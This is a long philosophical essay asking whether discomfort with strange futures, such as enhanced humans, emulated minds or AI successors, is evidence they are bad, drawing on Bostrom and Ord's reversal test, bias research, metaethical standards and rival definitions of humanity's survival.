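Suppose a pollutant gets into the world's water and will cut healthy lives from 80 years to 60. Doctors have a drug that permanently adds 20 years. Nearly everyone would want to use it, and the lifespan would stay at 80. Decades later, the pollutant starts to wash out. Because the drug's effect is permanent, people will now live to 100 unless somebody intervenes. Almost nobody would say that governments should keep the pollutant in the water, or encourage heavy smoking, to hold the lifespan at 80. But if it is better to let people live to 100 in this case, it is hard to see why the same result would be bad when the drug produces it in a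 world that was never polluted.

The test works because "status quo" can mean either the present value of a trait or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. People attached to the present value will take the drug when the pollutant arrives, and people attached to not intervening will let the lifespan rise when it leaves. The objector also cannot raise costs and risks again, because anyone deciding whether to keep the pollutant has already had to consider them.

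This argument has a gap, because people may refuse to keep a pollutant in the water simply because they object to poisoning anybody, even if they don't value long lives. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally, and they limit their conclusion to consequences.

Both tests have less force against the futures that disturb people most. They need a quantity that can go up or down, but replacing humans with machines is not a change in any single quantity and has no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the reversal test also gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The test therefore works better against someone who rejects living to 85 than against someone who rejects living to 8,000. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal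 test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook one way of passing it. Some philosophers also hold that it can be rational to favour a thing because it already exists.

Enthusiasts for enhancement may also be biased. *Biases in bioethics*, a review of the field, describes an "extension bias", the assumption that more of something is better. Its example is the argument that more intelligence is better than a normal amount.

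### Do people favour the present?

Bostrom and Ord review experiments which suggest that status quo bias is common. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although roughly half must have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord do not rely on this result, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts.

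They put more weight on a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to their service, for instance by buying a generator, but that seems unlikely to fully explain such a large difference.

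Psychologists also study *existence bias*, the tendency to treat the fact that something exists as a sign that it is good, and *longevity bias*, the tendency to treat how long it has existed in the same way. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that both depend on how strongly a person resists change, and that in earlier data the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. So it would be unfair to assume that any particular critic of a strange future has these biases.

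A preference can be right even when it is strongly biased. If every student who received the gift they preferred kept it, more than half of those who refused to swap had the one they preferred. The experiments also concern small choices with familiar outcomes. They give us reason to check a preference for the present, but they don't show whether that preference is mistaken when the alternative is a society nobody has seen.

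### Expecting to stay the same

People may also find future values alien because they underestimate how much values change, including their own. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important things like success and security were to them now, then gave either the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or those they expected to give ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. Thirty-year-olds, for example, expected less change over the next decade than forty-year-olds remembered over the previous one. The same was true of personality and tastes. In a study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band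 that was their favourite ten years ago perform that week.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory instead of measuring actual change. The researchers had partly addressed this for personality, using a separate project that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a similarity scale where 1 would mean no change, the Americans' two results scored 0.52. The study participants' current and remembered personalities scored 0.51, and their current and predicted personalities scored 0.65. By this measure, the participants remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But this compares Americans with people recruited mostly through a French television show's website, and the two groups filled in different questionnaires.

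Later results are mixed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared American adults' predictions with what the same people later reported, using three survey waves about nine years apart. In a later reply to critics, they said most people were accurate or expected too much change. Research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, described in The Psychologist and based partly on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans, found that susceptibility to the illusion differs between cultures. The evidence about personality is stronger. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated the main personality traits among the most stable, but records of 166,971 people in four countries showed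 that those traits change about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction.

So there is some reason to doubt someone who says of a future society, "I could never live like that". But these studies cover decades of a single life, not centuries of a society, and they do not show whether people change for the better. Someone who gradually stops caring about honesty may also have failed to predict that change.

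### The sense of moral decline

People's alarm about where society is heading would deserve more weight if they could reliably tell when a society was getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examined 177 survey questions about whether people were becoming more or less moral, which 220,772 Americans were asked between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

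If people who believe morality is declining were right, survey respondents in each decade should have described the people around them less favourably than respondents in the decade before. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions about current behaviour, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in line. About 4.5 million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

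In another study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at various times, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.14 for twenty years before the respondent's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth, and 4.27 for 2021. So on average, people thought the decline began around the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest this is because people hear mostly bad news about strangers and because bad memories fade faster than good ones. They say this explanation fits their results but they have not proved it.

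This is good evidence that people misjudge trends in everyday kindness, but much weaker evidence about changes in values. The researchers left out questions about subjects whose moral significance had shifted over time or differed greatly between groups, such as going to church or men holding doors for women. That was sensible for their purpose, but disputes about strange futures are largely about such shifts in moral significance. A person could be wrong that neighbours have become less helpful but right that something important was lost as church attendance fell.

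The surveys show that people reported decline at about the same rate in every decade, whatever was happening at the time, so we can learn very little from their reports about whether things were getting worse.

### Dropped into another century

The philosopher Nicholas Agar describes a different mistake in *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think*, on the Oxford University Press blog. We tend to judge how happy people were in another era by imagining ourselves in it. A modern visitor to ancient Pompeii would be miserable among the dung, flies and rotting vegetables in the streets, but the Pompeians had grown up with them and minded much less. Agar uses the term *hedonic normalization* for the way people come to experience the conditions they grow up in as normal. He expects people of the 23rd century to find their starships ordinary and to pity us for our filthy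 cities.

When a reader asked why anyone would clean a street they were used to, Agar answered that people can find conditions normal without finding them perfect. The Pompeians would have preferred cleaner streets, but the dirt made them less unhappy than it would make us.

Agar argues against technological optimists, who he thinks take reckless risks because they overestimate how happy new inventions will make people. But his point applies equally to dread. A reader who imagines waking up as an em, working half her waking hours for a bare living, learns how she would feel on her first day but not how an em feels if it has never known anything else.

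Normalization is a reason to distrust our guesses about how a future would feel from the inside, but many objections to a future do not depend on those guesses. Being used to dirty streets did not protect people from disease, and a slave who finds slavery normal is still a slave. The normalization Agar describes is also a feature of human psychology that posthumans might not share.

### How much discomfort proves

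In an invented example, 100 of 200 possible futures are bad and the other 100 are good but strange. Someone who knew only that one of the 200 was coming would put the chance of a bad one at 50 per cent.

Now suppose that 90 of the bad futures would disturb people when they first heard about them, and so would 70 of the good ones, because strangeness is disturbing in itself. That makes 160 disturbing futures, of which 90 are bad. The probability that a disturbing future is bad is therefore

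0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56.

First discomfort has moved the estimate only from 50 per cent to about 56.

Suppose next that people study each future closely, as Hanson advises, and ask how its inhabitants live and whom its arrangements harm. Afterwards, 80 of the bad futures but only 20 of the good ones still disturb them, so a future that still disturbs them has an 80 per cent chance of being bad. Discomfort that fades is evidence that a future is good. People stop being disturbed by 10 bad futures and 50 good ones, so a future that disturbed them only at first has a one-in-six chance of being bad.

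The result also depends on how common bad futures are assumed to be. If only one future in ten were bad, initial discomfort would raise the probability that a given future is bad from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and lasting discomfort would raise it to about 31 per cent.

Kass would object to the assumption that study removes mistaken discomfort faster than justified discomfort. He quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, and he complains that films, cartoons and jokes have softened people up to the idea of cloning. He has a point. If familiarity halved people's discomfort with good and bad futures alike, they would still be disturbed by 45 bad ones and 35 good ones, and the probability that a disturbing future is bad would still be 56 per cent. Years of jokes about cloned sheep may make people calmer about human cloning, but people learn nothing from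 them about how a cloned child's life would go. With in vitro fertilization, people could see that the children had grown up without the predicted damage.

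## By whose values should a future society be judged?

Critics of in vitro fertilization and the parents who used it agreed on what would count as harm to a child. Observers of a less familiar society may not agree with its members on what counts as harm. The two sides might agree on every fact, including that nobody there loves anyone for longer than a week, and still disagree about whether this is a loss.

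There are four obvious standards for judging a future society: the values we hold now, the inhabitants' own values, the values we would hold after better reflection, and moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Each fits naturally with a different view in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true. *Moral realists* think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. *Anti-realists* deny this and trace moral judgements, in one way or another, to the attitudes of the people who make them.

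### The values we hold now

People who write about the future mostly judge it by present values without saying so. In Vilaça and Karasinski's *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (2023), Danaher, a law lecturer who writes on the ethics of technology, says that forecasters predict how machines will change, then judge the effects by values they assume will stay the same. Debates about innovation in the European Union, for example, treat dignity, freedom and equality as fixed and ask whether a new technology respects them. Danaher says he has done this himself, but he doubts that anyone has reached the final set of values, because his parents still hold parts of the morality that the Catholic Church imposed on Ireland in their youth and he does not.

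A simple form of anti-realism supports judging by present values. If calling something good only expresses what the speaker cares about, people can judge a future society only by what they themselves care about. On this view, cruelty would not become acceptable even if everyone came to enjoy it, because someone who hates cruelty now also hates the thought of people learning to like it.

By this standard, a future tends to be worse the further its values are from ours. Grace defended roughly this position in the debate with Hanson that Lantz paraphrases. She thought it would be bad if the long-term future belonged mostly to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. Hanson replied, as he usually does, that values had already changed enormously. Grace suggested that only the means had changed, and that core values such as experiencing happiness had not. Hanson said the ancients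 cared much less about happiness than we do.

Hanson asked Grace for a specific change that would worry her, and she proposed AIs that only want to make a profit. He said people already want that. Grace thought that people want profit mainly so that others will like them. Hanson answered that people can't tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits, so they are badly placed to accuse an AI of wanting things for the wrong reasons.

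Grace agreed with Hanson that people don't know their own fundamental values, but she asked him to imagine a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was fairly sure that this world lacked whatever she cared about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that was. When Hanson asked whether she would be horrified to learn that her own behaviour was mostly a pursuit of status, she said her life differed from the ledger world because somebody was having an experience and enjoying it. Hanson thought conscious experience might be cheap to provide, and said that manufacturers would supply it if customers would pay 5 per cent more for a robot cook that had experiences. Grace suspected that customers might prefer the cook without them.

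Grace is right about the ledger, because people can recognise a future empty of value even if they cannot define what they value. But her example only rules out futures that would be empty by almost anyone's standard. The em cities are full of experience, work and friendship. To judge them by present values, we would need to know how much those things matter to us compared with, say, a free afternoon, and Hanson's point about self-ignorance is a serious objection to the idea that we can.

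When Grace pressed him for his own view, Hanson said he would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, however weird they become, than a humanity that blocks change, stays in the solar system and slowly decays. He also thinks it neither feasible nor fair to control what they become. He said that people in 1960 did not try to dictate what all later computers would be like, and Grace replied that they did build the computers they wanted at the time. In a later debate, Mowshowitz asked Hanson how bad a future would have to be before he wished people had never built AI. Hanson found such judgements very hard, but said that a vast uniformity would disappoint him because he hopes for something complex and interesting. So Hanson also judges the future by a value he holds today, though a great many futures would satisfy it.

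Judging the future by "our" values also requires deciding who "we" are. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. If the beings who shape the future lacked only our capacity for boredom, for instance, they might replay one perfect experience forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be content with that. If so small a difference ruins the future, then his friends would ruin it by Yudkowsky's standard, and Yudkowsky might ruin it by theirs. People also change when they read a book or fall in love, so nobody could trust anyone except their present self. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as the result of certain assumptions, not as a view anybody holds. One assumption is that some agent will push the whole future as hard as it can towards a single goal. Small differences in values do much less harm in a society where many people pursue different things.

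### The inhabitants' own values

*Moral relativists* hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the outlook of some society. A relativist might say that a future society should be judged only by its own outlook, so that if its members approve of it, nobody else has anything to add. Danaher recommends a "Copernican shift" in which we stop treating our values as the centre from which to measure all others. This can seem to support the relativist, but the same reasoning counts against treating our descendants' values as the centre, since theirs may also be only one set among many.

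Huxley's *Brave New World* shows what can go wrong when a society is judged by its inhabitants' approval. Technicians half-starve the embryos of future rocket mechanics when they are the right way up and feed them well when they are upside down, so that the adults will be truly happy only when standing on their heads. Nurses let the babies of a low caste crawl towards books and roses, then frighten them with alarms and electric shocks until they hate both. Children of a middling caste hear a recording in their sleep about how glad they are to belong to it. Nearly all the adults are content, and the controllers send the few who are not to islands, so by the standard of approval this society is about as acceptable as a society can be.

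The same problem occurs in real life, in milder forms. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were if anything more deprived. A government that relied on the widows' reports would have concluded that they needed very little.

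Technology could produce adaptive preferences in whole societies. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), Danaher argues that technology changes values by making them easier or harder to achieve and by changing how they rank against one another. For instance, people in a city full of cameras might stop caring about privacy because hardly anyone can have it, or because they have lived without it and found that they miss very little. Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. A preference that comes from experience should survive when the options change, but an adaptive one would probably disappear if people could have privacy again.

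Elster's test detects sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they cannot have. It misses the conditioning used by the controllers in Huxley's *Brave New World*, because a low-caste adult would recoil from a book even if it were free and nobody was watching.

The idea of adaptive preferences can also be abused. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that outsiders use it to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Anyone who finds a future society repellent could dismiss its inhabitants just as easily. Serene Khader, who writes about women's poverty, limits the idea to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that were formed in bad conditions, and that the person might well give up in better ones. The restriction is sensible, but applying it requires an account of flourishing, which the inhabitants may not accept.

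### Two contented cities

Suppose two future cities have abolished the family. Children move into dormitories at seven and rarely see their parents again, and in each city 94 per cent of adults say they are glad of it.

In one city, officials play recordings to infants at night and give them a drug that dulls longing, and no library contains an account of family life. In the other, a few reformers proposed the dormitories three generations ago, and opponents still publish arguments against the dormitories. Some parents kept their children at home, so their neighbours could compare how the two groups of children turned out. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave.

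In the city of recordings, 94 per cent of adults would have approved of whatever the officials chose, even daily beatings, so their approval is no evidence that the dormitories are good. In the arguing city, fewer adults would probably have approved if the children had been miserable, so approval there is evidence, but not proof. Majorities can argue badly, and the other 6 per cent may have a just complaint.

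The dormitories themselves are not necessarily worse in the city of recordings. The officials may have chosen a good arrangement by luck, and the children may be just as happy. But if the arrangement is bad, nobody who lives there can find out.

An observer cannot use the inhabitants' own values to show why the arguing city's approval should count for more. People raised on the recordings may see no value in comparing the alternatives, and may consider the other city's arguments a nuisance. To prefer informed approval, the observer has to use a standard from outside at least one of the cities.

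### What we would think on reflection

That preference suggests a standard based on the values people would hold if they knew the facts, thought clearly and took their time. Many anti-realists find this attractive because it allows for moral error without requiring moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Yudkowsky proposed a version called *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on it.

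A future society that shocks us by our present values may still be acceptable if, on reflection, we would come to accept it once we understood it. In Lantz's account of a third debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and quickly catches up with modern views on women and race. Aaronson found the speed implausible, but thought that after a decade here Plato might find our world ordinary. Hanson answered that many people would expect Plato to accept our views only because he was human, and would expect other kinds of minds to drift away from our values. Plato might also simply have got used to our world, as Kass feared people would get used to cloning.

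Even among humans, agreement on values is far from certain. Carlsmith calls the claim that most people would converge on similar values a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He borrows Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco, several of which share a track for many stops, then split and end at opposite sides of the map. Religious and secular theories agree on familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, one theory might imply that we should fill the universe with drugged rats, and another that we should sing hymns for eternity in chambers of semiprecious stone.

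Similar moral theories can agree about ordinary cases but disagree about extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would run a hospital in much the same way, but a universe with nobody in it would be a disaster to classical utilitarians and, at least in theory, ideal to negative utilitarians. The futures that test our standards are mostly extreme cases, where such theories disagree.

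A person does not have a single set of values that reflection would reveal. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith argues that young children are partly like clay, with no settled outlook for a parent to consult, and that adults remain partly like clay too. Someone who reflected for 500 years might reach one view if they started with Buddhist texts and another if they started with Nietzsche. They would also first have to become a being that could live that long, and so perhaps one of the posthumans whose values were in question.

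Reflection therefore gives a clear answer only where people with different starting points would end up agreeing. They would very probably all condemn a society that depends on torturing unwilling people, but no one knows whether they would agree about the em cities.

### Moral truths that nobody chose

If moral realism is true, disagreement after reflection is less troubling, because some of those who disagree are mistaken. C. S. Lewis defended a realist view in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed that cultures all over the world had recognised one objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and he collected quotations from many of them to illustrate how far they agreed. By this standard, neither the inhabitants' satisfaction with a future society nor our horror at it would determine whether it was right.

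If there are moral facts, it is hard to see how anyone could know them. Eyes and ears respond to physical objects, but there is no obvious way for moral facts to affect people's opinions, and people who sincerely look for these facts disagree about what they are. Carlsmith considers this the best objection to moral realism, but he notes that a similar puzzle arises about mathematics, where few people conclude that there are no truths to know. He gives realism some chance of being correct and wants people to be in a position to notice if it is.

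Moral realism also does not imply that people's values will stay the same. Danaher observes in *Axiological Futurism* that even if there is an eternal set of moral truths, people's awareness of them and attitudes to them have changed, and may change again in either direction. A realist therefore has the same reasons as anyone else to wonder what people will value in 300 years, and no better way than reflection to judge whether they will be right.

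Lewis thought that much more depended on moral realism. He imagined a generation with the power to fix the values of everyone born later, and called its rulers "the conditioners". He argued that a teacher who believes in the moral law passes on something that binds teacher and pupil alike, as old birds teach young ones to fly. In his view, a teacher who thinks values are only natural facts shapes pupils for purposes they know nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with chickens. Lewis concluded that without objective value, all such influence is tyranny.

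If he is right, an anti-realist cannot explain what separates the two contented cities, since open argument would be just a politer kind of conditioning. Carlsmith accepts that when two people disagree about what matters most, an anti-realist struggles to say how persuading the other person differs from rearranging their mind. But Carlsmith points out that the unpleasantness of a conclusion is not evidence against it, and that if there is no moral law, pretending there is one would not make anyone free.

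Carlsmith also thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. A bystander diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. The bystander has chosen what values will exist, but has not broken into Alice's house and altered her brain. Bob can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about. His character has causes, but so does everyone's, so he is as free as anyone else.

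This distinction works better for some of Huxley's cases than for others. The babies were crawling happily towards the roses before the shocks began, so the nurses overrode something the babies already wanted. The rocket mechanics never had any other preference to override. If something is wrong with how they live, it must be that a life spent longing to be upside down is a poor one, which is a judgement about the outcome. Carlsmith himself says that his distinction doesn't fully answer Lewis's worry.

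### Developments and departures

In *Species Identity* (2018), the philosopher Adam Morton proposes a way to accept some, but not all, descendants who differ from us. He starts from an idea associated with Derek Parfit, that what should matter to a person is whether some later individual carries on their point of view and interests, rather than whether that individual is literally the same person. Morton applies this to the whole species and argues that we have reason to promote the interests of future humans mainly because they will see the world much as we do and will identify with us, as we do with them.

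Morton then describes two possible sets of successors. One is a self-centred, aggressive and ecologically careless race with a lot of human DNA. He says we should think twice about leaving them a planet that suits them, and that we might even favour a non-human species that would ruin their plans. The other cares for the planet and for one another much better than we do. They have thought things through more deeply than we can, so they don't share all our values, but they think we were on the right track in a primitive way. Because their values are developments of ours, Morton thinks we should let them use their better judgement, and make sacrifices for them if necessary.

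Under the proposal, we start from what we care about now and defer to those who have developed it further through reflection. A major strength is that ancestry doesn't matter. A descendant who tortures children as an art form, to use Morton's example, has no claim on us just for being descended from us. But the proposal works only if we can tell whether later values develop ours or depart from them.

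Danaher's analysis of value change helps in comparing a future society's values with today's. He divides a system of values into four parts: a list of what is good and bad, an account of who counts morally, a ranking of what matters most, and an attitude to take towards valuable things, such as promoting or protecting them. A society can add to or subtract from the list, widen or narrow the circle of those who count, or change the ranking. Knowing which kind of change has occurred is not enough to tell whether it is an improvement. The end of slavery widened the circle, and most people regard that as progress, but they disagree about whether widening it again to include robots would be.

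A more promising test is whether the inhabitants could justify the change to us, starting from something we already value, without first altering our minds. Abolitionists could do this with slaveholders, who already believed it was wrong to treat a person as livestock but were mistaken about who was a person. The torturers might argue that we value art too and that they merely take it more seriously. But we think preventing a child's suffering matters far more than any artistic achievement, and they have given us no reason to reverse that ranking.

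The test works less well over long periods. Suppose that, to relieve suffering, one generation takes a drug that softens grief. The next notices that grief comes from strong attachments and begins to discourage them. Its children, who are not strongly attached to anyone, find raising a family tedious and hand their babies to professionals. Each generation could give the previous one a reason it might accept, yet within a century society is most of the way to *Brave New World*. So every step would have to be a development, and the people at the start would also have to be able to accept the whole series of changes, knowing where it ends. They might disagree with one another about whether to accept it.

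Morton's better successors raise the opposite difficulty. If they have thought more deeply than we can, we may be unable to follow their reasons, and we can't tell a development we can't follow from a departure. We would have to trust them based on results we can check, as a patient trusts a surgeon. Morton's examples are of this kind, since we can see whether a being looks after its sick and keeps its rivers clean without understanding its philosophy.

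Morton is less convincing when he says that you should work against the interests of a later person who will be biologically continuous with you but will share none of your outlook and pursue nothing that matters to you. Someone can lack your values without opposing them. A society of beings who spend their lives composing scents that no human could smell would neither advance nor harm most of what we care about. Its members might also be able to suffer, which would give anyone who cares about suffering a reason not to wreck their plans.

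### Societies beyond our ethics

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks that some futures would be so inhuman that none of our standards could apply to them. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he says that the murder of one individual would be nothing, "not even a sneeze", to a mind that spans a planet or a digital being that can copy itself without limit. He says that applying our ethics to such societies would be as absurd as applying them to lions, but he also holds that we should prevent such futures.

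These two claims do not fit together well. If we cannot morally judge a society, we cannot judge it bad, so its badness can't be our reason for preventing it. On its own, Hoel's claim that such societies fall outside our ethics supports only withholding judgement. Yet he calls these futures horrors, and near the end of his essay he says that anything other than humanity would be "unrecognizable and immoral".

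Hoel reaches these verdicts by ordinary moral reasoning. He expects genetically enhanced people to be arrogant and cruel, because their parents will have chosen intelligence over empathy. He fears that intelligent machines may have no conscious experience, in which case a world of them would contain nobody. He thinks that joining human brains into a single mind might amount to killing billions of people. Anyone can understand and dispute these objections, but they work only if our ethics does apply to such futures.

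Hoel also holds that being human is morally valuable in itself, apart from happiness or pleasure, and this premise could support prevention too. He thinks *Brave New World* describes a dystopia, although its people are happy, because they have no human relationships or human ways of living. He admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", and offers as a rough guide the "Shakespeare Test", which is whether a future civilisation still resembles something in Shakespeare's plays and whether its members could still appreciate them. Huxley's society fails, since one of its own controllers says that nobody there could understand a new play like *Othello*. But this premise is a judgement, based on present values, about what would be lost. It does not depend on the claim that inhuman societies are beyond judgement, and whether such an attachment to humanity is justified is a separate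 question.

There is also reason to doubt that many societies would be as far beyond us as Hoel supposes. Danaher thinks people are not trapped inside their own moral outlook and can become "tourists" in others, even though psychologists and philosophers have found that readers resist stories that ask them to endorse a morality they reject, a reaction called *imaginative resistance*. Historians of science do something similar when they work out what it was like to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it themselves. In the interview with Vilaça and Karasinski, Danaher also describes work by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who traces morality to seven basic problems of cooperation. Counting the stable solutions to those problems gives just over 2,000 possible moral systems, and many more if the solutions can be mixed. If Curry is right, any beings who still had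 to live with one another would face problems that we recognise. A planetary mind with no neighbours might not face them, so our ethics is least likely to help us judge that kind of society.

Someone who could not judge such a mind might still have a cautious reason to prevent it from replacing humanity. Human society contains much that we know to be good, and it would be reckless to exchange that for something whose worth nobody could estimate. But this reason would not apply if the mind formed around a distant star and left humans alone, and a person with no opinion about its worth would then have no reason to stop it.

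## What must continue for humanity to have survived?

The objection that other minds would replace humanity depends on what counts as humanity surviving, and people who agree that it should survive can mean very different things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes two people who sincerely oppose human extinction but want nearly opposite futures. One wants to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while the other counts artificial successors as part of humanity and might even be glad to see them take over.

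### The species or its successors

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, humanity would die out with its last member, so it is easy to tell whether it has survived. But several philosophers who study extinction risk reject the definition because they don't think the species itself is what matters.

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. He says that if our descendants changed so much that they could not have interbred with us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes about humans in *The Precipice* (2020) because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If people "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents",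 he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that human extinction would be such a great loss from an impartial point of view because humans are unusually intelligent and have an unusually high capacity for well-being. It would therefore not be concerning in itself if our descendants evolved into another species. Even if artificial minds or some mutated competitor replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe, provided they were also intelligent and sentient. Greaves wants "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" to survive.

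These definitions can include too much. Suppose a plague killed everyone, and twenty million years later the descendants of raccoons built cities. They would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, but their existence would hardly mean that humanity had survived. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* raises this problem with Bostrom's wording and quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom wrote that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Ord's definition excludes the raccoons' descendants because people did not give rise to them.

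Greaves allows in a footnote that even unconscious machines could replace humanity without catastrophe, if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. She defines a catastrophe by how much value it destroys, and she may be right about how good that future would be. But humanity could fail to survive even if very little value were lost.

### Survivors, a virus, misery and uploads

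The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, uses four cases to work out what people mean by the word.

In her first case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. The species still exists, yet she doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would find this comforting. Next she imagines a virus that leaves people alive but takes away their ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In another case, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a worldwide tyranny. She suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived in any of these cases, although *Homo sapiens* had.

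This suggests that humanity consists of what humans can do and how well they live. She tests that idea with her last case, in which everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or artificial intelligence becomes conscious and takes over. The machines reason, make discoveries and have emotions. They feel no physical pain, never fall ill, and have plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". If humanity is only a set of abilities and achievements, it has continued without any human beings. Derek Shiller has even argued that people should make way for such minds.

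Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and that by this definition it has ended in all four cases. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that bodies matter because it may matter to us that our own kind are the ones who reason, have culture and flourish, even if it makes no difference to the universe.

The first three cases are weaker evidence for Finneron-Burns's definition than they seem. Greaves counts a permanent return to subsistence and a lasting world dictatorship as existential catastrophes because they could be about as bad as extinction, but she does not say that humanity would be extinct. Someone can find the two survivors' situation as dreadful as Finneron-Burns does and still think that humanity has survived.

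Her definition also has an odd consequence in the case of universal misery. If the tyranny fell after eighty years and people began to flourish again, humanity would have gone extinct and then come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity existed throughout and suffered for eighty years. Finneron-Burns notes, in discussing another philosopher, that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or might only be what makes it valuable. The second view fits this case better. Of the three cases, the virus is the hardest to describe as survival, because nobody could pass on anything that people had thought or made.

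### Evolving into something else

Suppose people gradually evolve over 300,000 years into what biologists would classify as a new species. Its members can reason, enjoy music and read translations of our books. Finneron-Burns uses "humans" to mean *Homo sapiens*, so by her definition humanity would have ended at some point. But nobody could have noticed, because every child would have belonged to the same species as its mother.

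In a footnote, Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in humans evolving into a new species, and she takes this as a sign that people do not really care about preserving the species. That fits badly with her definition, which requires human bodies. She could fairly easily repair it by using "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, as she mentions scientists do, since the genus would probably include the new species. But evolution would eventually take our descendants outside that genus too.

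A more lasting fix would refer to ancestry. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli considers a category called H, which covers *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to it. That relation includes descent and may also include the ability to appreciate and further develop our culture. In Sauchelli's example, environmental damage leads all our successors to develop the inherited traits of a new species, but they still speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Sauchelli suspects that at least some people who worry about extinction would not call this our extinction.

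This repair makes the definition depend on an organism's origin as well as its body, so nobody could tell whether an organism belonged to H by examining its body alone.

### Frick's forest

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick compares two reasons for wanting humanity to continue. One is that more happy people would get to live. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind its capacities for language and rational thought, its response to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. This value gives us a reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on".

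The two reasons can lead to different conclusions. In one possible future, a trillion people all live at once and nobody is born afterward. In another, ten billion people live in each of a hundred generations. Both contain a trillion lives, so if those lives are equally happy, someone who only wants as many happy lives as possible has no reason to prefer the longer future. Frick does, because he wants humanity to last. He adds that people can cherish and protect something that has final value without wanting more instances of it.

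Finneron-Burns thinks Frick has slipped here from valuing humanity to valuing humans. If humanity is all human beings taken together, there can only be one of it, so "more instances" has to mean more people. But if respecting the value of people never requires anyone to create more of them, it would be permissible for everyone to stop having children, even though humanity would die out. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She says his principle works for the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without building a second one. She compares humanity to a forest, which we can preserve without planting another forest, but only if we replace the trees that die.

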